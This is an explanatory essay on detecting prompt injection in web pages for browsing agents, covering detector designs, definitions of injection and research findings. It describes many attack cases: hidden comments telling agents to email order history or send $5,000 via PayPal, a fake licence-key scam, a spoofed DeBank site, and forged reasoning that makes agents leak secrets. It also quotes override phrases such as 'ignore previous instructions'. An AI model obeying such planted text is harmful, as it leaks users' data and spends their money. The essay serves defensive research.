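# Detecting Prompt Injection in Web Pages and Judging an Agent's Actions: Two Separate Problems

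## How a browsing agent reads pages and takes actions

A browsing agent is a language model that reads web pages and takes actions in a browser, such as clicking, typing and sending, to carry out a task for its user. Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome are commercial examples, and Browser Use is an open-source framework for building one. Much of what these agents read comes from people the user has never met, yet the agents often work inside the user's logged-in accounts, where they can spend the user's money and send email in the user's name.

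That combination makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, where someone places text or imagery in content the agent reads in order to make it do something its user did not ask for. Developers have two broad kinds of safeguard against it. A content detector checks whether the page contains an injection. Action review checks whether the user's request and the rules in force justify what the agent does. The two safeguards make different judgments from different inputs, and they can reach different results on the same run.

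### One turn of the cycle

Take an invented example. A user types: find me the cheapest cartridge that fits my printer, under £30.

The model controls the browser only through a program called the harness, which fetches pages, passes them to the model and carries out the actions the model proposes. For example, the harness loads a shop's page, converts it into a form the model can take as input (a page view), and adds the page view to the model's context. The context is everything the model works from when it produces its next output, and it already holds the operator's standing instructions and the user's request. The model then proposes an action, such as "click element 1582". The harness performs the click and reads the changed page. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes or gives up.

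Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the loop into six steps, two of them optional: a lookup in an outside database and written reasoning before the model picks its action. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the loop more compactly. At step $t$ the page is in state $s_t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t = O(s_t)$, and it chooses an action $a_t$ based on $o_t$ and its goal. Because the model has no direct access to $s_t$, only the parts of the page that the conversion $O$ keeps can affect its choice, and these can include text that no human visitor would see.

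Browsing agents commonly use four views of a page. HTML is the page's source code. Markdown is plain text with light formatting. The accessibility tree is the outline that browsers build for screen readers, and a screenshot is a picture of the rendered page. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study of web agents, shows one old Wikipedia home page in three of these views. A link is a tag with several attributes in the HTML, a patch of pixels in the screenshot, and a single line in the accessibility tree that gives its role and name and marks it as clickable.

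The view also determines how the agent acts. Iqbal (2026) explains in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that with a text view, the harness attaches an identifier to each element and the model names the identifier. With a screenshot, the model has to give coordinates. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can pick a button lower down the page, while a text view may include that button from the start. A comment in the HTML source, which browsers do not display, can reach an agent that reads HTML but will not appear in a screenshot. Converting a page can also remove or alter an injection. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *BrowseSafe++*, which has 38,675 pairs of attacked pages and clean copies, they therefore had to check that every injection survived in all four views.

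*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes one text-based harness in detail. At each step, the model receives the user's instruction, its last action with any error message, the current web address, and an accessibility tree cut down to the visible, clickable elements. When the conversation exceeds its budget of 26,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the harness replaces the oldest turns with a short summary. It always keeps the standing instructions and the latest page, which a stranger may have written.

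A page can change while an agent is deciding what to do on it. In Chrome's "auto browse", the model runs in the cloud while the clicks and keystrokes happen on the user's own device, as 9to5Google's *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro* (2026) describes. Jiang and colleagues show the timing problem on the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and partly covers the spot an agent has already decided to click, so the click lands on the advertisement. They tested ten open-source agents and found the weakness widespread. They propose comparing the page with its earlier state just before acting, which shortens the window for such changes from seconds to about a hundred milliseconds. This failure involves no prompt injection, and the agent's decision was right for the page it saw.

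### Instructions and data in one stream

A model can act on a sentence in a product review because the review and the user's request reach it as parts of one sequence. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents the simplest case as $\mathcal{F}(p \,||\, d)$, where $\mathcal{F}$ is the model, $p$ is the prompt that describes the task, $d$ is the data, and $||$ joins the two strings. Whoever wrote $d$ can put instructions in it. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) give the example of a forum thread that a user wants summarised. Deep in one branch of comments, an attacker has written that anyone asked about the page must stop and follow only the steps below.

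Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and carelessly written sites ran them. The fix was to send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this fix can't be applied to language models, because they have no separate internal categories for instructions and data and only predict the next token from all the tokens so far.

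Developers put tags around each stretch of text in the model's context to assign it a role, such as user message, model reasoning or tool output. Web pages usually arrive as tool output, which training is supposed to teach the model to use without obeying. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how closely the model's internal representation of roles follows these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only from their effects. They then took a conversation that included some of the model's reasoning and put all of it inside user tags. The classifier still identified the reasoning passages as the model's own reasoning, with an average probability of 85%, compared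 with 83% when there were no tags at all, which shows that the style of the text affected the result more than its tag did.

The same confusion shows up in behaviour. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page while they had access to a file of secrets. A fake user command hidden in the page made the agents leak the file in 0–2% of attempts for every model but one, which leaked it in 26%. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the range rose to 56–70%. The models were of the GPT-5 generation or older, so we can't infer current models' rates from these results, though the explanation may well still apply.

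*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. Such a model can still resist nearly every attack, and the theorem does not rule out safeguards in the code around the model.

Browsers stop code from one site from reading or changing another site's content, and a paragraph of plain text cannot send anything anywhere. Iqbal argues that page views lose this separation, because once the harness has turned the page into text, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button are both just text. Unlike the review, the agent can send an email, and if the review's wording influences the model, the agent uses the user's authority on behalf of someone who has none. Security engineers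 call a program in that position a confused deputy.

### Two places for a safeguard

A content detector can run after the page is converted and before it is placed in the agent's context. Let $x$ be the page, in whatever view the agent will get, and $u$ the user's task. The detector computes $D(x)$, or $D(x, u)$ if it also gets the task, and returns "flag" or "pass". Chen and colleagues' detection tests use $D(x)$, so the detector gets one view of the page and no information about the task. When they put their own detector in front of a working agent, flagged pages never reached the model. The agent instead got a notice that the page was blocked and continued with the task.

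A second gap lies between the model proposing an action and the harness executing it. Let $a$ be the proposed action, $R$ the rules in force (the operator's policies and any limits the user set), and $h$ the recorded history of pages read, actions taken and results. An action check computes $V(a; u, R, h)$. In *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026), the check can let the action run, pause it for a human, or block it. Claude in Chrome has an automated check of this kind, and its developer, Anthropic, states that the check can see the latest screenshot. Text written by a stranger can therefore reach the check as well as the model, as part of $h$.

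An agent's actions can also be audited after a run ends. *DriftNet* (2026) presents a system that works only from the record of a finished run. The system suits any agent that logs its actions, but it cannot stop those actions.

The detector $D$ does not take an action as input, so it can flag a page even if the model would have ignored the planted instructions. $V$ receives the page only as part of the history, and it must determine whether the action $a$ is defensible, which roughly means that $a$ follows from the request, the rules and the recorded facts without further assumptions. An action can pass that test even when one of the recorded "facts" is a lie.

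### What the scores count

Research on detecting prompt injection often reports recall and false-positive rate. For example, if a detector flags 180 of 200 pages that contain an injection, its recall is 90%. If it also flags 30 of 1,000 clean pages, its false-positive rate is 3%. Neither rate is enough on its own, because a detector could get perfect recall by flagging every page, or avoid all false positives by flagging none.

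Attack success rate measures the agent together with any defenses it has. If attackers make 50 attempts and 2 achieve their goal, the rate is 4%. Zhao and colleagues also require that the injected text affected the run, so that mistakes the agent makes on its own don't count as successful attacks.

An attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how many tries the attacker had. Chen and colleagues first ran injections as they had found them, and these succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 2.05% of 1,024 cases. They then let an automated attacker revise the text after each failure (an adaptive attack), with up to 64 attempts per case, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked. The rate rose to 30.66%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests.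 The figures do not conflict, because they come from different models under different attacks.

### Three versions of the cartridge page

In the printer example, suppose the shop sells two cartridges within the budget, one at £14 and one at £24, and the £14 one fits. The page could be any of the following invented versions.

| Version | What the page contains | What its writer wants |
|---|---|---|
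| A | A customer review telling AI assistants to email the user's order history to an address the user has never seen | The order history |
| B | A false statement that the maker has recalled the £14 cartridge and only the £24 one fits | A dearer sale |
| C | The shop's own line asking visitors to enter their printer's model number to check the fit | A correct order |

Either safeguard could probably stop the attack in Version A. The review contains an order addressed to AI assistants, which is the kind of text a detector is meant to flag. Even if the detector misses it, an action check should stop the message, because finding a cartridge doesn't require emailing the user's order history to a stranger. Version B looks much harder. The agent recommends the £24 cartridge, which is under £30 and, as far as the record shows, the cheapest that fits, so there seems to be no reason for an action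 check to block it. The check may not even run, because in Zhao and colleagues' formal model it applies only to tool calls, and a reply to the user goes straight out. That leaves the detector, which does process the text containing the lie, but the lie contains no command and may not count as a prompt injection. Version C should pass both safeguards. The detector seems more likely to block it by mistake, because the line is an instruction on a web page, while typing in a model number is plainly part of finding a cartridge that fits.

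## What makes text on a page a prompt injection

A content detector needs a better rule than "flag any instruction", because version B of the cartridge page misleads the agent without giving it an order, and version C gives a harmless order. Researchers disagree about what the rule should be. They define prompt injection by the form of the text, the writer's intent, the effect on the agent, or the writer's authority. All four definitions cover version A, the review telling AI assistants to email the user's order history to a stranger, at least when the agent obeys it. But they give different results for much of the text people actually put on web pages.

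### Four definitions

A prompt injection can be defined by its form, as a command addressed to an AI. This definition is the easiest to apply because it requires only the page itself. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". It found 27,860 matches but accepted only 12,075 as injections after checking them in context. The same phrases also appear in tutorials, code samples and news articles about prompt injection.

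Khodayari and colleagues kept a match only if it worked as an instruction to a machine. This rule excludes the quotations but still lets in some harmless text. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens an article about attacks with a "Directive for AI agents" telling them to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. This is a command to an AI, but obeying it makes an agent safer. In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to an even broader rule, arguing that existing detectors typically treat any instruction in outside content as malicious, so a grammar tool could set one off by recommending the active voice.

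An intent-based definition counts text as an injection if someone planted it to make an agent do something its user did not ask for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies an attack's effect by what the attacker designed it to cause, so the classification stays the same if an agent obeys the text on one run and ignores it on the next. But a detector has to infer the writer's purpose from the page, and even people who study these pages professionally disagree about what that purpose is.

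The definition by effect has a precise form in *ARGUS* (2026), which presents a defense for agents. Let $u$ be the user's task and $C$ the content the agent has read, so that its next action is $\pi(u, C)$. An attacker adds text to one item in $C$ and turns it into $\widetilde{C}$. The attack succeeds when

$$\pi(u, \widetilde{C}) \not\equiv \pi(u, C),$$

where $\equiv$ means that the two actions are equivalent for the purposes of the task. As a test of whether an attack worked, this is fine, and *ARGUS* uses it that way. As a definition of injection it would be odd, because the same text would be an injection against one model and nothing at all against another. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials of injections on 13 models. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page view preserved the page's structure. Going by effect,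 hardly anything they found would count. Honest text also changes what agents do: a lower price on the page should change the recommendation.

Authority is about who is entitled to decide. Developers want models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) ranks the operator's instructions first, then the user's, then anything in third-party content. A web page is in the last group, though the operator or user can give it authority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a permission checker whose decisions the operator has told the agent to follow. A document does not gain authority just because its text claims to contain an authoritative decision.

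*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) extends this from commands to claims. It defines outside content as an injection when the content is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, however it is worded. In the main example, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item, and the user has told it to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence states a refund of $1,074.99. The buyer's figure is an injection even if it comes with no instruction to pay. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave, a false damage claim would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for the buyer's own reasons.

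This definition is harder to apply than it sounds. Two annotators checked 111 draft cases against three conditions: the attacker controls the content (control), the user's request settles who or what decides the matter (authority), and accepting the content would cause a specified harm (harm). They agreed on 84.7% of cases for authority, compared with 92.8% for control and 98.2% for harm, even though Zhang and colleagues had designed the cases to make authority explicit, which real users rarely do.

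### Hard cases

Some of the cases below come from live pages. Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published in April 2026, reports a scan of the public web that found pranks and requests for AI summaries to include extra context. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes one prank, "Tweet like a bird", and describes a request for AI to tell users to check the facts themselves.

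| Text on the page | Form: a command to an AI? | Intent: meant to divert the agent? | Effect: does it change what the agent does? | Authority: does the writer overstep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version C: enter your printer's model number | No, it addresses shoppers | No | Yes, the agent types the number | No |
| "Tweet like a bird" | Yes | Yes, as a joke | If the agent obeys | Yes |
| A request that AI not summarise the site | Yes | Disputed | If the agent obeys | Depends on the operator's rules |
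| A request that AI tell users to check the facts | Yes | Only to add a caution | If the agent obeys | Slightly |
| A hidden label for screen readers | No | No | Seldom | No |
| Version B: the false recall notice | No | Yes | If the agent believes it | Depends on which source should decide |

The bird prank and the request to check facts have the same form, and both overstep under a strict reading of authority, since a website's owner doesn't decide how an agent writes to its user. Google calls the request benign and the prank mostly harmless, but says that guidance of this kind could easily turn malicious if it added misinformation or sent users to other sites. Zhang and colleagues probably wouldn't count either as an injection, because they require a harmful outcome. Whether the definition requires harm affects users, who lose access to a whole page when a detector blocks it over a joke.

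Researchers disagree most openly about site owners who tell AI to leave their content alone. Khodayari and colleagues classify such notices as defensive, under data protection. Google puts deterring AI agents in a separate category from the two it labels malicious. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani describes a hidden notice that said the copyright owner had forbidden AI answers and told the AI to write a poem about corn instead. He lists it as a denial-of-service attack. The owner may well have a say over who copies the site, but not obviously over what an agent tells a user who has opened the page. If the operator has told the agent to honour such notices, the agent is right to do so, for the same reason as with the permission checker.

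Hidden text can be a sign of prompt injection, but it isn't proof. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends before the page. But web developers also hide text for good reasons, such as providing labels that only screen readers announce. Sewani notes that one attacker used a standard styling class made for such labels.

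The definitions differ most on Version B. The recall notice contains no command, so a definition based on form would not count it as prompt injection, even though its writer plainly means to mislead. If the user had asked the agent to check recalls on the maker's own site, a false notice on the shop's page would clearly fit Zhang and colleagues' definition. But the user's request names no source, and Zhang and colleagues leave such cases out of their benchmark, while allowing that they may still be prompt injection.

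Classifying text by authority gives the most sensible results across the table, but a detector needs the user's request and the rules in force, as well as the page, to determine authority.

### One sentence, two tasks

Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the agent should summarise that sentence with the rest of the document and not send the report. The sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Version C also depends on what the user asked for. Typing in the printer's model number helps an agent find a cartridge, but if the user had only asked about the shop's returns policy, the agent would have no reason to give the shop that information.

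A detector that computes $D(x)$ from the page $x$ must return the same answer under both tasks, so whenever the correct answers differ, it gets one of them wrong. The page alone is usually enough to judge an instruction in a product review to email a user's order history to a stranger, because almost no task would justify following it. Errors are more likely when an instruction sounds like part of somebody's work.

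Some properties of an attack don't depend on the task. Chang and colleagues sort injections along nine dimensions and list what a person needs to know to assign each label. A person can generally tell from the text alone whether the attacker has encoded the instruction, split it into pieces or made it conditional. They need to know the user's task to judge whether the instruction is on topic, whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content, and whether it lets the original task finish. Other labels depend on the system. For example, an email asking for details of a company's stock-market listing may be a normal request if a colleague sent it and an attack if anyone else did.

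In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested how detectors perform without this context. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the two emails in each pair differing by one clause. In a contracts email, for example, the clause said either that company policy had already authorized the recipient's AI assistant to send acknowledgments, or merely that an automated reply would be fine. Neither version used phrases like "ignore all instructions". Given only the emails, Meta's detectors Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

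The result is weak evidence of how better detectors would perform, because developers had trained these two to recognise the phrases that the emails left out. A stronger model could probably learn to notice a claim of prior authorization, but it still couldn't determine from the email whether replying was appropriate, because that depended on what the user had asked for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian paired each email with two requests, one for only a summary of pending messages and one for the agent to reply and confirm receipt. A reply was wrong under the first request and right under the second, whichever clause the email contained.

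Knowing the task doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Llama 3.3 70B, acting as the agent, had the user's request in its context, but when that request was only for a summary, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authorization and 49.8% of the others. The small gap suggests that the false claim contributed little to the problem and that the model mostly failed to keep to the user's request.

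Jia and colleagues define prompt injection relative to the user's task, sorting outside content into three classes: content with an instruction that tries to override the task, content with an instruction consistent with the task, and content with no instruction. Their detector measures how strongly a language model connects the content to the user's request. On tool outputs, the better version of the detector missed 2–3% of overriding instructions and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other content, averaged over eight subject areas. GPT-4o wrote the test material, including the harmless instructions, so live pages may well be harder to classify. Still, the experiment shows that a detector can make use of the user's task when that task is available.

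### What people have found on live pages

Google scanned pages from Common Crawl, which adds two to three billion pages a month. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the surrounding document, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the raw matches were educational material about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and attempts to keep AI agents away, one of which lured agents to a page that never stops loading.

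The malicious cases, which aimed to steal data or delete a user's files, were few and mostly crude. They rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the percentage shows the direction of change better than the size of the threat. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, where browsing agents with access to a user's accounts do some of their work.

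Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections in Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of them, while 1.8% came from comments and other user posts. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates covered 95% of these. The most common template was an instruction for the AI to return random numbers. Only 13 were attempts to extract data. Website owners seem to have aimed many of these injections at companies that scrape their sites, but browsing agents can encounter them too.

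Some of Sewani's ten examples, which Forcepoint published in the same week as Google's scan, are more malicious. An HTML comment gave an agent step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and a visible passage contained a command for deleting files. A hidden paragraph asked AI summaries to credit the site's author and repeatedly insert the word "cows". Sewani could not tell whether the repeated word was a test or deliberate noise. The report doesn't establish that any of the ten worked on a real agent.

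Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) tests live attacks on 26 models. In one campaign, scammers had built fake documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. They used text outside the visible area and metadata meant for search engines to tell agents that buying a $3 licence key would fix an error. On the visible page, they offered the same worthless key to human programmers. Zscaler gave its test agent a payment tool with no spending limit, in a sandbox with no real money. Four models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama.

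The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site told models to ignore earlier directions and treat the site as the official one. Zscaler asked the models which sites they could trust for DeBank, and varied what else they had to go on:

- With the genuine site included, no model accepted the fake.
- With other sources but not the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
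- With the fake site alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

Zscaler's conclusion that a known-good reference helps is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In each setting, the genuine site would have changed the answer of only one model in 26.

### Spotting a lie

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that is disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among ordinary chores, the email includes a request to look up an employee's name and address, and a statement that the reader's AI assistant has full authorization to submit these details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research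 the day's emails about a new employee process.

To catch this email, a filter would need to know whether the meeting took place, whether anyone gave the authorization and whether the compliance system is real. OpenAI argues that this is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that such filters don't usually catch fully developed attacks. It proposes limiting the damage that a deceived agent can do, much as companies cap the refunds that a customer service worker can give.

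Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a related claim. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The approval may be real or invented by an attacker, but the agent has the same information in both cases and can't check. It must therefore pay with the same probability $p$ in each. It falls for the attack with probability $p$ and refuses the honest request with probability $1 - p$. Since these add up to 1, the agent can reduce one error only by increasing the other. The proof doesn't establish how often an agent is in this position, which depends on what it can verify. An agent that can look up the approval isn't in this position, and neither is a model that can compare a page with the real DeBank site.

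But most of the injections people have found are much less subtle than the kind OpenAI describes. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of theirs simply tried to replace the AI's current task, and Chen and colleagues labelled 37,095 of the 38,675 injections in *BrowseSafe++* as explicit in style. Even OpenAI's email includes instructions to "the assistant" about what to submit and where, and the fake DeBank site contained the familiar order to ignore earlier directions. A detector with no information about the restructuring could still treat the email as suspicious because it contains instructions for the reader's software.

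This is a good reason to run a detector, but the counts probably make attacks look more explicit than they are. Khodayari and colleagues searched for set phrases, so they could find little else. Chen and colleagues kept a page only when models judged that it contained an instruction attempting to redirect an agent from its task, so a false recall notice like version B would probably have been left out. The counts and OpenAI's account can also both be right, because the counts are of the most common attacks and OpenAI was writing about the most effective ones. The explicit commands in Khodayari and colleagues' trials seldom worked, so a detector good at catching only those would mostly block text the agent would have ignored anyway.

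## How detectors examine a web page

A chat message is usually short and comes from one person, while a web page can run to tens of thousands of tokens and mixes the site's own writing with code, advertisements and visitors' comments. A detector may have to find a single planted sentence in all of this. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues point out that a complex task can take an agent dozens or even hundreds of tool calls, many of which bring in text from strangers, so the detector also has to work fast.

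### Why a page is harder than a chat message

Most of a web page's content is unrelated to any attack. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes discussion threads with hundreds of nested comments, and simple landing pages padded with navigation bars, tracking scripts and long lists of country codes. A language model given the whole page can miss an injection buried in this material.

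Websites also often give visitors instructions, such as "sign in to continue" or the printer shop's request for a model number. Many pages have harmless content in places where attackers put injections, such as code comments and hidden form fields. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues added such content to their test pages as distractors and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of clean pages that pass. Across more than 20 models, balanced accuracy averaged about 90% on pages without distractors and 81% on pages with three. It changed little between three and twelve distractors. Only 44 pages had no distractors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

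A program that extracts a page's text may also keep text that visitors never see, such as HTML comments and security tokens in hidden form fields. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel site where an HTML comment contains instructions for a trip-planning agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside address. The paper also describes white text on a white background and text made of zero-width characters.

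The models that Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues tested were better at detecting hidden injections than visible ones. Balanced accuracy averaged 91–92% for injections in HTML comments, hidden form fields and data attributes, and about 75% for injections in visible paragraphs. An instruction to an AI probably stands out in a field that normally holds a code. But the researchers inserted fixed text into the hidden places, whereas they had a language model rewrite the visible text so that the attack would blend in. The gap may therefore reflect the wording as much as the placement.

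Converting a page to another view can also remove the injection. When an injection did not survive in all four views, Chen and colleagues moved it and tried again, dropping the page after three failures. This stage reduced the number of live-website pages from 48,092 to 33,561. Some of the dropped pages may have failed for another reason, since a model also had to judge the clean copy harmless in every view.

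Even an injection that survives conversion can become harder to detect. In Markdown, recall dropped by 14–16 points for three types of attack, including those that give the agent a new role, but by only 4 points for explicit orders to ignore previous instructions. Perhaps the subtler attacks are easier to recognise when the HTML shows where the text sits. Detectors also catch different attacks in different views. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, detected 73.7% of attacks in its best text view, and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted as a detection. An operator who used all three would also get the false positives from each.

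If a system can run a detector on only one view of a page, it should use the view the agent receives. A detector that reads HTML can miss words inside an image, which an agent working from screenshots will read. It can also block a page because of an HTML comment that the agent would never have seen.

### Recognising the wording of known attacks

Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, is a classifier small enough to run on an ordinary processor. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, it takes a plain string of up to 512 tokens and labels it "benign" or "malicious". It receives no information about the user's task. The classifier comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, both built on DeBERTa, a family of language models that analyse text but do not write it.

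The classifier is deliberately narrow. hipocap's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a reposted copy of Meta's own card, defines text as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The previous version also had an "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. The review in version A of the cartridge page contains a request for AI assistants to email the user's order history, but it need not contain any phrase about ignoring instructions, so Prompt Guard 2 could reasonably pass it.

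Chennabasappa and colleagues chose this scope because override attempts are repetitive and follow patterns that a small model can learn. They also made two changes to reduce errors on unfamiliar text. Attackers sometimes break up words or insert spaces to keep a classifier from recognising a phrase, so Meta changed how the model splits text into tokens. Meta also added a penalty to the training loss for strongly negative "energy" on benign examples, alongside the usual penalty for wrong labels. Energy is computed from the classifier's raw scores and becomes more negative as those scores grow. The added penalty discourages the model from becoming extremely confident about the particular harmless texts in its training data.

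For longer text, Meta recommends splitting it into segments and scanning them in parallel. The longest pages in Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues' tests had about 80,000 tokens, which would make 157 segments. If one flagged segment is enough to flag the page, small error rates add up. Suppose that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of clean segments and that its errors are independent. The chance of flagging a clean page of this length is then

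$$1 - 0.999^{157} \approx 14.5\%.$$

Errors on the same page probably aren't independent, so the real rate would be lower, but any detector that examines a page in pieces has this problem to some degree.

### Giving a large model a written policy

Developers can also give a large language model a written policy describing prompt injection and ask it to classify the page. Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models this way, using a policy from the earlier *BrowseSafe* paper. The policy goes in the system prompt, and one view of the page follows as the user message. The model must return 0 for safe or 1 for a violation, with a short explanation. It does not receive the user's task.

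The policy defines prompt injection as an attempt to override the AI's behaviour, redirect the user's request or manipulate how the AI processes content. It covers both hidden and visible injections, and under it the model should prefer "safe" unless the malicious intent is clear. One of its examples is a polite notice that gives an email address for customer service updates. The notice contains no command, but it counts as a violation because the address imitates the site's real domain. A model that follows this reasoning can detect attacks that Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to catch. It might also flag the false recall notice in version B, but only if something on the page showed that the notice was false.

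Operators can change such a detector by editing its policy, without any training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models are built for this and take a developer's policy along with the content to classify. A large model can also connect distant parts of a page, which a classifier can't do if it gets only 512 tokens at a time.

A detector that outputs only 0 or 1 is hard to tune, because the operator can only reword the policy and test again. A detector that outputs a score lets the operator choose a threshold, accepting some loss of recall to get fewer false positives. One of the sixteen models, Jev 1.13, does return a probability under the same policy. Models can also decline to answer. On HTML pages, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the clean ones, so an operator would have to decide whether to count a refusal as a flag.

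### Building a pipeline around the classifier

Large models can also be slow. In Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically took more than 20 seconds per page, which is too long to wait at every step. Their own system, BrowseSafe, uses a smaller model that they trained for the task, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active at a time. They designed a pipeline that determines what this classifier reads and when:

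1. Developers mark each of the agent's tools that can return untrusted content, such as those that fetch web pages, emails, calendar events or files. Tools that only do calculations generally stay unmarked. Every call to a marked tool triggers the detector.
2. The system extracts the raw content and removes anything an AI has added to it, such as a summary. A summary might leave out the injection, or the injection might have influenced it.
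3. If the content is longer than a fixed limit, the system cuts it into chunks that do not overlap. The classifier labels the chunks in parallel while the agent's own model plans its next step.
4. The system combines the labels. With $r_i = 1$ for a malicious chunk and $r_i = 0$ for a benign one, the result for the page is $r_1 \lor r_2 \lor \dots \lor r_n$, so a single malicious chunk is enough to flag the page.
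5. If the page is flagged, a placeholder replaces it. The placeholder explains that the system blocked the content but leaves out the details, because a description of the attack could itself mislead the agent or help the attacker to improve it.

The classifier therefore gets raw page text without the user's task, and the pipeline outputs one decision about the whole page. Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues also propose sending borderline pages to a slower reasoning model, which performs better on unfamiliar attacks. Security teams could then use the results to find new attacks that the classifier performs poorly on.

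Splitting a page into chunks can make an injection harder to detect. A split can fall in the middle of an injection, leaving neither half suspicious enough to flag. An attacker can also deliberately spread an attack across the page. The researchers give the example of text in the footer that works together with code at the top, and leave this problem to future work. Their published scores don't measure the effect of splitting, because every model in those tests received the full page.

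The training data mattered as much as the pipeline. When the researchers trained the model on simple attacks and ordinary clean pages, it memorised words common in attacks and did poorly on realistic ones. So they added harmless text generated by similar rules to the attacks, so that the model could no longer identify an attack just by suspicious words or unusual placement.

### Testing suspect parts against the rest of the page

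Wang, Liu and colleagues' system, also called WebSentinel, looks only at the parts of a page where an attacker is likely to have added something. It takes the page's HTML, again without the user's task, and returns a verdict on the page and the location of each contaminated part. A site owner can use these locations to delete a malicious comment or find out who posted it.

WebSentinel first extracts eight types of segment: forms, duplicated elements, pop-ups, comments, emails, messages, issue reports on the coding site GitLab, and code that alters the page's pixels. It finds seven of these by searching for patterns in the page's code. For example, a form always begins and ends with the same tags. Pop-ups vary too much for this, so it uses the language model GPT-4o to find them. On a set of clean pages with pop-ups, pattern matching found 1% of the pop-ups, the model with a simple prompt found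 65%, and the model with a detailed prompt found all of them.

In the second step, GPT-4o examines each segment together with a shortened version of the page. WebSentinel first removes scripts, styling and repeated menus, then anything irrelevant to the segment in question. If the segment is a comment, for instance, it keeps the main post and the chain of replies around the comment. The model states the purpose of the page and the function of the segment. It then answers a series of questions, giving evidence for each answer:

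- Does the segment copy the identifier of another element?
- Does it repeat a job that another part of the page already does?
- Does it mislead or pressure the reader?
- Does it use misleading language to ask for sensitive data?
- Does it look like a normal part of such a page?

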